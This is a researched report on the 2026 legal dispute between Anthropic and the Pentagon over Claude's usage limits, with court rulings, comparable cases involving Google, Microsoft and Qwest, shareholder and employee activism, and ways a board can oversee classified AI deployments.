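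An agency normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before using the 2018 act, but the agency head can postpone this for an urgent national security reason. A supplier that objects has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review the decision. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the act as rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary ways to wind down a contract.

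### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other orders. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime, but the maximum penalties are only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The government has used the Defense Production Act to obtain goods ranging from weapons parts to medical supplies, but it is much less clear that the act could force a developer to drop its usage policy. The Pentagon could argue that it was ordering an existing product, Claude, and that the policy was not part of that product. Anthropic could point to federal rules that let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier does not provide. A version of Claude retrained to refuse less would arguably be a different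 product. No court has decided the question, because the government threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did.

A government order would give directors some legal protection, since the act shields companies from damages for complying. The board could also truthfully say that it had not dropped its limits voluntarily, but the model would still be used without them.

### Pressure through other agencies and contractors

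The president can tell executive branch agencies what to buy, within the limits of procurement law and the Constitution. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon can therefore also lose sales to agencies outside the dispute if the White House orders them to stop buying from it.

Contractors that earn most of their revenue from the military are especially easy to frighten, because they can replace Claude but not the Pentagon as a customer. If the defense secretary says contractors may not deal with a supplier, many will comply before anyone checks whether the secretary has that power. An unlawful order can therefore do the supplier a good deal of damage in the weeks before a court blocks it.

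### From the fall 2025 talks to the refusal

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began in fall 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and centered on Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made terms allowing any lawful use the policy for the whole department.

Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for hard limits on AI-enabled surveillance and weapons in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. News stories quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, both worried about the "noise" this was creating.

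Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. In her account, he said nothing about Claude being insecure. The government has not disputed her account.

He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

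These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is indispensable. The District Court later took this inconsistency as a sign that the security concern was not genuine. The Pentagon could reasonably call a product both essential and risky if the danger is that its supplier will withhold it. But its formal justification also warned of backdoors and hidden biases, and it is hard to see why anyone who believed those warnings would want to force the company to keep supplying the model.

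Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The directives of February 27

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it would have six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phaseout, he would use his full powers, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

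Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He also declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, while Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI signed its classified agreement the same day.

Other agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies. A State Department message said to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut off access, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

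### The March designations and the removal order

Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Their factual basis was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after the public announcement.

Michael said the risk began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". It grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company supposedly asked for a role in approving operations. Michael then complained that Anthropic had used the talks for public relations, become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The complaint about the press seriously hurt the government's case in court, because criticizing the government is protected speech.

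On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here", but the talks failed. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the ban into its suppliers' contracts. The District Court dates this order to March 5, while *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6.

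Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under the 2018 act must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic could contest only the February directives and the measures under the older statute before a trial judge in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked those measures and directives on March 26, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

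On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. Fox News (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

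Meanwhile, the government was growing interested in Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Amodei spoke with senior White House officials on April 17, and Anthropic called the discussions productive. News reports around then said that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. NASA had also begun deploying it, weeks after cutting off at least some access to Anthropic's services.

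### The Northern District of California's ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. She relied heavily on what officials had written at the time, including their attacks on the company's "arrogance" and Michael's complaint about the press. In her view, the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its own model.

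The judge also found that the designation violated section 3252, because Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before losing business. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no basis in the statute. She called it a "secondary boycott", meaning an attempt to hurt a company by punishing those who deal with it.

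By then the government had dropped much of its original case. It conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and argued mainly that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Before the ruling, Lawfare reported a related worry that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its policies.

Lin did not grant everything Anthropic asked for. She rejected its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers and dismissed claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

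### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas argued from the text of the 2018 act that the supplier need not be an adversary, because the act refers to "any person". He reasoned that when Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks the company wants to prevent, it "manipulates" the product so as to "deny" a function the government wants. He had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

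Anthropic had argued that it could not change a model once the Pentagon installed it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. He also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable milder option, because checking every possible use of Claude by every contractor would be slow and expensive.

The majority thought that neither the missing notice nor the lack of an earlier hearing changed the outcome. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19 and considered the company's answer before refusing, on June 3, to change its decision.

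Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's First Amendment passage. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion hurt the company, but found no causal link between them because of the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an award in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted against the company only when it refused the contract term.

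Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. In its summary, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reverses her position, saying she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. The list begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, which suggested to her that manipulation also has to be subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract and defended them openly. She concluded that Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a security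 threat.

| Issue | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The February 27 directives and the section 3252 designation | The exclusion under section 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Timing of notice | The government should have heard Anthropic first | A hearing afterward was enough |
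| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Set aside the designation | Left the exclusion in force |

The statutory rulings are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The disagreement about motive is much harder to reconcile because both courts were looking at the same officials over the same few days. Before the rulings, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) questioned the retaliation claim. In his February 26 statement, Amodei both refused to sign and publicly criticized the Pentagon, so it is difficult to tell whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the response.

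The majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it is much weaker at explaining why Hegseth tried to bar a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude for its accounting. Judge Lin was reviewing that ban and the D.C. Circuit was not, so each court may have been right about much of what it was judging.

Henderson's reading of the statute fits its context better, though the majority's fits the literal words.

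Taken literally, the majority's definition would cover nearly every frontier model, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards on the Pentagon's classified cloud, so it too can deny a function the government wants. A secretary would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary, but the D.C. Circuit was deferential on that point. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in court, but it makes a fair complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

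### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the petition's four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the required notice on the strength of one conclusory sentence about urgency, and the majority wrongly excused this as harmless.
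- An American company received less procedural protection than groups the government calls foreign terrorists.
- Hegseth's own words about the company's "ideology" show retaliation.

Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the petition, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

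The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts turn down most such petitions, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling elsewhere improve Anthropic's chances.

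Congress could also settle the matter. A July 2026 defense bill contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Who should decide lawful military uses?

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, because voters elect them and do not elect an AI company's directors. If three or four companies build all the best models and share a view about surveillance, their contracts could restrict the military more effectively than a statute, and voters would have no direct way to change those terms.

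Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders can't be sure a critical tool will work if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

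Anthropic's simplest reply is that refusing to sell something is not a veto. The Pentagon could still conduct any lawful operation with another company's model, and it quickly signed agreements with several suppliers. This argument is convincing as long as there are other suppliers and time to switch, but it is weaker during a war, because replacing a model that analysts use every day might take months. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by using more than one supplier and settling the terms before it depends on any of them.

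Another reply concerns the word "lawful". In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and Congress has passed few laws on AI surveillance. A limit in a contract may therefore restrain officials on questions Congress has not yet considered. The government can make the strong counterargument that Congress should fill the gap, and that a chief executive has no better claim to fill it than a general does.

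Anthropic has a stronger case when it talks about what its product can do, just as an aircraft maker can warn against flying above a certain speed without making military policy. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. That argument works well for autonomous weapons, where the objection was mostly about reliability, but less well for surveillance, where much of the objection was that the law had fallen behind, which is a political judgment.

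At the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao seemed more troubled by the technology itself. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But both descriptions also apply to the models that replaced Claude.

The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, and it may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work if the Pentagon cannot accept Claude's limits there. But it does not justify trying to destroy the company's unrelated business. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) similarly criticizes officials who bring flimsy security allegations against a business and attack it on social media.

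### The decision as a board would face it

On the evening of February 24, the directors of a company in Anthropic's position would have had three days to decide whether to drop its limits. Their agreement with the Pentagon would have been worth at most $200 million over two years, and probably much less. A company of this size could easily have afforded to refuse if the contract had been all that was at stake.

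The threat of the designation matters far more. Anthropic later presented evidence that it could lead to canceled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported in April that the D.C. Circuit was not sure how large the harm would be. Directors would have known even less about the likely harm in February.

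Suppose the directors estimate that the government's threatened measures would cost the company $2 billion in revenue over two years if they were carried out and the courts let them stand. They put the chance of this at 25 percent. The expected cost of refusing is then $700 million, which is the $200 million contract plus a quarter of $2 billion. If the company otherwise expects $20 billion in revenue over those two years, the expected cost is 3.5 percent of that revenue.

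Accepting could also cost the company money, because engineers may leave and customers who chose it for its principles may go elsewhere. If the directors think these losses would exceed 3.5 percent of revenue, refusing is the better choice even for shareholders who care only about money. If the chance were 60 percent, refusing would cost $1.4 billion, or 7 percent of revenue. These figures are invented, and reasonable directors could disagree about all of them.

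A board that accepted the Pentagon's demand to drop limits on two uses could record that the law would still restrain the Pentagon, that the company would keep some influence over how the military used its model, and that it should not risk thousands of commercial relationships over uses the Pentagon might never attempt. A board that refused could record that the model was not reliable enough for those uses, that the company's reputation depended on its limits, and that giving in once would invite further demands. A group of investors later supported Anthropic's refusal in court.

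Delaware law would very probably protect a decision either to accept or to refuse a term limited to lawful uses. Accepting the term does not commit the company to breaking the law, unlike the illegal business plan that got Massey Energy's directors into trouble. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could also give weight to the people its models affect and defend either choice on that basis. It is not publicly known whether the board voted on Anthropic's refusal.

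The main legal danger for directors is deciding too quickly. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent for approving a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting at which they saw almost no documents. Three days is enough time for directors to inform themselves better. They could ask for a list of customers that also work for the Pentagon, a lawyer's opinion on each threatened measure, and the engineers' evidence on the two disputed uses. They should also find out whether any director has an interest in a company that would gain or lose from the decision.

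Later events do not settle who would have been right. Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that the dispute did not ruin the company, but Lin blocked the February directives after only about four weeks, which no director could have counted on.

### Qwest and the NSA

Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, may have gone through a less public version of this dispute 25 years earlier. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, claimed that the NSA asked the company in February 2001 to take part in a program that he thought might be illegal. Qwest refused, and according to Nacchio, the government then withdrew opportunities for contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

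Nacchio had a strong reason to claim that the NSA retaliated. A jury convicted him in 2007 of insider trading over shares he sold in 2001, and part of his defense was that he had expected secret government business to lift the company's results. His claim about the NSA became public in court papers later that year, and no court has found that the agency retaliated.

There is better evidence that Qwest turned the NSA down at least once. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that after the September 11 attacks, the company had declined to hand over customers' calling records without court approval. Nacchio's lawyer confirmed that Qwest had refused government requests for such records.

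Qwest's directors would have had less freedom than Anthropic's. Nacchio believed the requests violated communications law, which directors may not knowingly break to win a contract. Anthropic was refusing uses that the government considered lawful, so its board could choose to allow or refuse them. Still, the companies that helped the NSA after September 11 suffered little for it, because Congress gave them immunity from lawsuits in 2008.

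Anthropic could show a judge the president's post, Hegseth's post and a signed designation as evidence of retaliation. If an agency simply awards its next contract to someone else, a company that suspects retaliation may never be able to prove it, because the decision leaves no such record.

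## What employees, journalists and shareholders have brought to boards

In most of the known disputes over military uses of commercial technology, employees or reporters raised the problem before the company acknowledged it. Employees usually write to the chief executive. Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both sit on their companies' boards, so at least one director received each of the main letters to those companies. The public rarely learns whether the other directors discussed the letters.

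### Project Maven

Google began work on Project Maven in 2017, supplying software that helped the Pentagon pick out vehicles and people in drone video. Employees learned about it from colleagues, and the press reported it in March 2018. About 4,000 employees then signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology.

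Google at first defended the work, saying the software only flagged images for people to review. Managers told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but leaked emails indicated that executives hoped the business would grow to as much as $250 million a year. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI Principles.

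The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers. Palantir now supplies the main Maven platform, which later incorporated Claude, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights.

### The Army headset and Axon's drones

Microsoft's employees tried something similar in February 2019 and failed. The company had won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for US soldiers, and public Army documents listed increased "lethality" as an aim. More than 200 employees eventually signed a letter asking Nadella and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to cancel the contract and set up an outside ethics board. Nadella replied within days that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them.

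Poor test results did the Army's headset program far more harm than the letter had. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and another company, Anduril, took over the program in 2025.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, already had an outside ethics board of the kind that Microsoft's employees wanted. Its members advised the company but had no power over its directors. In June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned because the company had not consulted them first, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). Axon paused the project and later that year set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of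 products.

The advisers' resignations had more effect than their advice weeks earlier, when most of them opposed even a small trial of the drones with police. Schuett and colleagues argue that an ethics board works better if it can communicate directly with the directors, who need an ally in the company that is independent of management. But they acknowledge that an ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything.

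### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

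The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

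Nadella had met the unit's commander in late 2021, when he was already chairman of Microsoft's board. He called the partnership "critical", according to the leaked documents. Microsoft said that he attended for only ten minutes, that the meeting was about cybersecurity, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. If that is right, Microsoft did not know what it was storing even though its chairman had met the customer in person.

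After employees protested and the press reported on its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an initial investigation had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. Microsoft staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company warned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

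That limit does not explain why the review missed Unit 8200's project, because the data was on Microsoft's servers. IHRB has a better explanation, which is that the people who knew the project best were the least open with the reviewers. Some of the project's engineers had served in Unit 8200. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was, but could easily guess from the talk of audio files and full servers.

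Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. On September 25, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

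But Microsoft must have had much of this evidence in May, since a cloud company knows how much storage it is billing for and where. The reporters had told it which unit, which service and which country to look at. A supplier can use billing records to check, without reading any files, whether a customer is using far more storage than its stated purpose requires, though the records can't show that a file is a phone call.

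The decision probably did not stop the surveillance. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeated claims that the unit moved its data off Microsoft's Dutch servers soon after the article appeared, possibly to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment.

The consequences inside Microsoft took longer. In November 2025 it added a channel, Trusted Technology Review, for employees to report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an investigation, and Microsoft placed the Israeli subsidiary under its French one, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* cites sources who said the investigation examined whether Israeli staff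 had fully informed the company's leaders.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised better reviews before it signs national security contracts and further reviews when a project changes. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may be the most important step, because an employee with a clearance from the customer's government may be legally unable to tell Microsoft what the customer is doing.

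The summary gives few facts. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that the summary omits the departures in Israel. It also does not mention Microsoft's board, so the public cannot tell when the directors learned of the problem or what they did about it. The directors had legal as well as ethical reasons to care. IHRB reports that storing the data in Europe exposed Microsoft to European Union law, which alarmed the company. That exposure brings this case closer to a legal red flag than a letter objecting to a lawful contract would be.

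In August 2025, Microsoft also fired four employees who had taken part in protests over Gaza, including a sit-in at Smith's office, saying they had broken company rules. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that the firings look retaliatory and may deter other employees from reporting abuses. A company can reasonably punish people for occupying an office, but it then has to work harder to convince other staff that the official channel is safe to use.

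### Google and OpenAI in 2026

On April 27, 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. According to The Next Web, the press reported the next day that Google had signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon. Google may have signed before Pichai received the letter.

Some employees had known about the negotiations for weeks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He complained that Google could not veto the government's uses and had agreed to modify safety filters when the government asked. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another DeepMind researcher, who said that many colleagues still did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them. The letter eventually gathered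 about 1,000 signatures. Google kept the agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

OpenAI's employees achieved more by protesting. The company's February agreement led staff to object, customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign. Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and within three days of signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the additional surveillance language. Customers and outside lawyers were complaining at the same time, so the change was not due to employees alone.

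On March 13, a group of employees from both companies, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief at the D.C. Circuit in support of Anthropic, a competitor.

### Have employees lost influence since 2018?

Google employees probably have less leverage than they did in 2018. About one in 20 signed the Maven letter that year, compared with about one in 200 for the 2026 letter. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff once used to organize. Managers also hope that AI will replace some engineers, so threats to resign worry them less.

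Google could give up Maven in 2018 without much fear of punishment. But by April 2026, its directors had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and several competitors had already accepted the terms that Google's employees opposed.

But starting the comparison with Maven makes employees' past influence look greater than it was. Microsoft's employees lost the argument over the Army headset only eight months after Google's employees won theirs over Maven, even though engineers were still scarce and well organized. Google also reportedly left the drone contest because of an ethics review, which suggests that its staff may still influence individual projects.

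Employees can also have influence by giving information to journalists. IHRB writes that outside journalism, rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing, prompted Microsoft to act against Unit 8200, but the journalists relied on Microsoft sources and leaked Microsoft documents. A few people with specific evidence achieved more than a much larger number who objected in general terms. Employees have lost much of their power to stop a contract by protesting, but they can still do a great deal by revealing facts that management does not know or has not admitted.

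### Investors in Anthropic's case

Nine investors and business groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in March 2026, and 14 signed a second in April. They included the Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, several funds that invest for social purposes, and the American Federation of Teachers, a union. The docket does not list them as Anthropic shareholders, and most are small compared with the company's main backers.

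Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's large shareholders, did not file briefs of their own in that court, though technology trade associations did. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, filed a brief supporting the company in its other case.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic despite the briefs. They may have been more useful to Anthropic's directors than to the judges, because they were public evidence that some investors would support a board that gave up military revenue.

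### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a public company can ask for a vote at its annual meeting, usually on a request that the board publish a report. Even a majority vote is normally only advisory. In July 2025, before the Guardian's article, sixty Microsoft investors with $80 million of shares pressed the company over misuse of its AI. The proposal that went to a vote asked Microsoft to assess how well it detects and prevents customers' human rights abuses. Combs (2025) reported in *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* that the lead filer was an order of Catholic nuns.

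According to Microsoft's *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), the company told employees about its new reporting channel a month before the vote and filed the announcement with the Securities and Exchange Commission because it concerned the proposal's subject. The timing suggests that the proposal mattered to management even though it was likely to fail.

One shareholder proposal at Microsoft received 26.34 percent of the vote on December 5, 2025, by the company's official count. Another, about data centers in countries with poor human rights records, received 27.48 percent. GeekWire noted that no other outside proposal came close that year. The board and some investors had recommended voting against the first proposal. ADL (2025), a Jewish civil rights organization, and its investment affiliate, JLens, welcomed the result. JLens considered the proposal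 aligned with the movement to boycott Israel.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote on a new version of the proposal on December 8, 2026. The text, published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group, covers misuse by customers in general. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites Unit 8200 as well as a Chinese surveillance company and US immigration enforcement. The filers now hold more than $300 million of shares, still only about 0.01% of Microsoft.

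At Amazon, similar proposals have concerned sales to governments generally, including police and immigration agencies. In 2019, only 2.4 percent of votes supported restricting sales of facial recognition to governments, but 27.5 percent supported an independent study of its risks. In 2022, about 40 percent supported a report on how Amazon vets customers for its surveillance and cloud products. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had little more than a tenth of the votes, so other shareholders could have passed the proposal without him. Support fell in later years.

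If Page and Brin cast 51 percent of the votes at Alphabet against a human rights proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. In that case, a total of 20 percent in favor would mean that about 41 percent of the other votes supported it. Raw totals therefore make Alphabet's outside shareholders look much less concerned than Microsoft's, even when both groups are equally concerned.

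Investor Advocates for Social Justice reports that 56 percent of Palantir's non-insider investors voted for a human rights assessment. That was only about 28 percent of the total vote, because the founders control nearly half the votes and opposed it. Anthropic's new public shareholders won't be able to pass such a proposal without its founders' support either.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to get their proposals put to a vote. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has made the same request of Oracle, which also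 supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

### What whistleblowers may say, and to whom

Federal law bars defense contractors from punishing employees who report certain wrongdoing, including violations of law related to a contract and substantial dangers to public safety. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or a company manager whose job includes investigating misconduct. A separate law covers contractors who work for intelligence agencies and gives them fewer places to report. Employees who report securities fraud at a public company are also protected. None of these laws protects an employee who gives classified information to a journalist.

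Suppose an engineer with a security clearance sees an analyst run the Tulsa phone search, which the company believes its contract forbids. The engineer can report this to the Pentagon's inspector general or to an executive with a matching clearance. But whistleblower laws may not protect the engineer from retaliation, because the search may be legal and these laws don't cover breaking a company's red line by itself.

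The engineer can't describe the search to a director who lacks a clearance. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for each offense. It has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. A leak like the one that alerted Microsoft to Unit 8200's storage would therefore be far more dangerous for an American engineer working on a classified Pentagon network.

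California's SB 53 creates one channel that does lead to the board. The largest AI developers must let employees who work on safety risks report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. The channel covers only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, so the Tulsa search would almost certainly fall outside it. A company could open the same channel to reports about red lines, but the reports would still have to leave out anything classified.

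## How a board can oversee a classified deployment

Directors can supervise much of a classified deployment without seeing the secret work. They can decide the riskiest questions themselves and require people with clearances to report to them. No leading AI company is publicly known to have a complete system for this.

The most detailed published plan comes from Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the company's Pentagon agreement and has since left. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, he proposes a review body of seven senior employees who would check government contracts against two red lines, one requiring human control over each use of force and the other forbidding the profiling of people from bulk data. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody evaluated the plan. He had suggested that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean,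 lead the review body, but Dean did not champion the proposal.

The system below combines parts of Turner's plan with practices from banks and defense contractors.

| Part | Input | Who acts | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | A proposal that meets a listed trigger | The full board | A recorded vote | Managers word the proposal to avoid the trigger |
| Review before signing | The draft contract and deployment plan | Lawyers and engineers outside the sales team | A written opinion | The company signs first |
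| Cleared committee | Briefings from cleared staff | Two or three directors with clearances | Advice to the full board | The agency denies access, or members grow too close to it |
| Summary reports | Alerts, complaints and audit results | Cleared staff | A quarterly unclassified report | Every report is reassuring and vague |
| Internal audit | Records, interviews and tests | Auditors who answer to the board | Findings with deadlines | Managers control the auditors' budget or targets |
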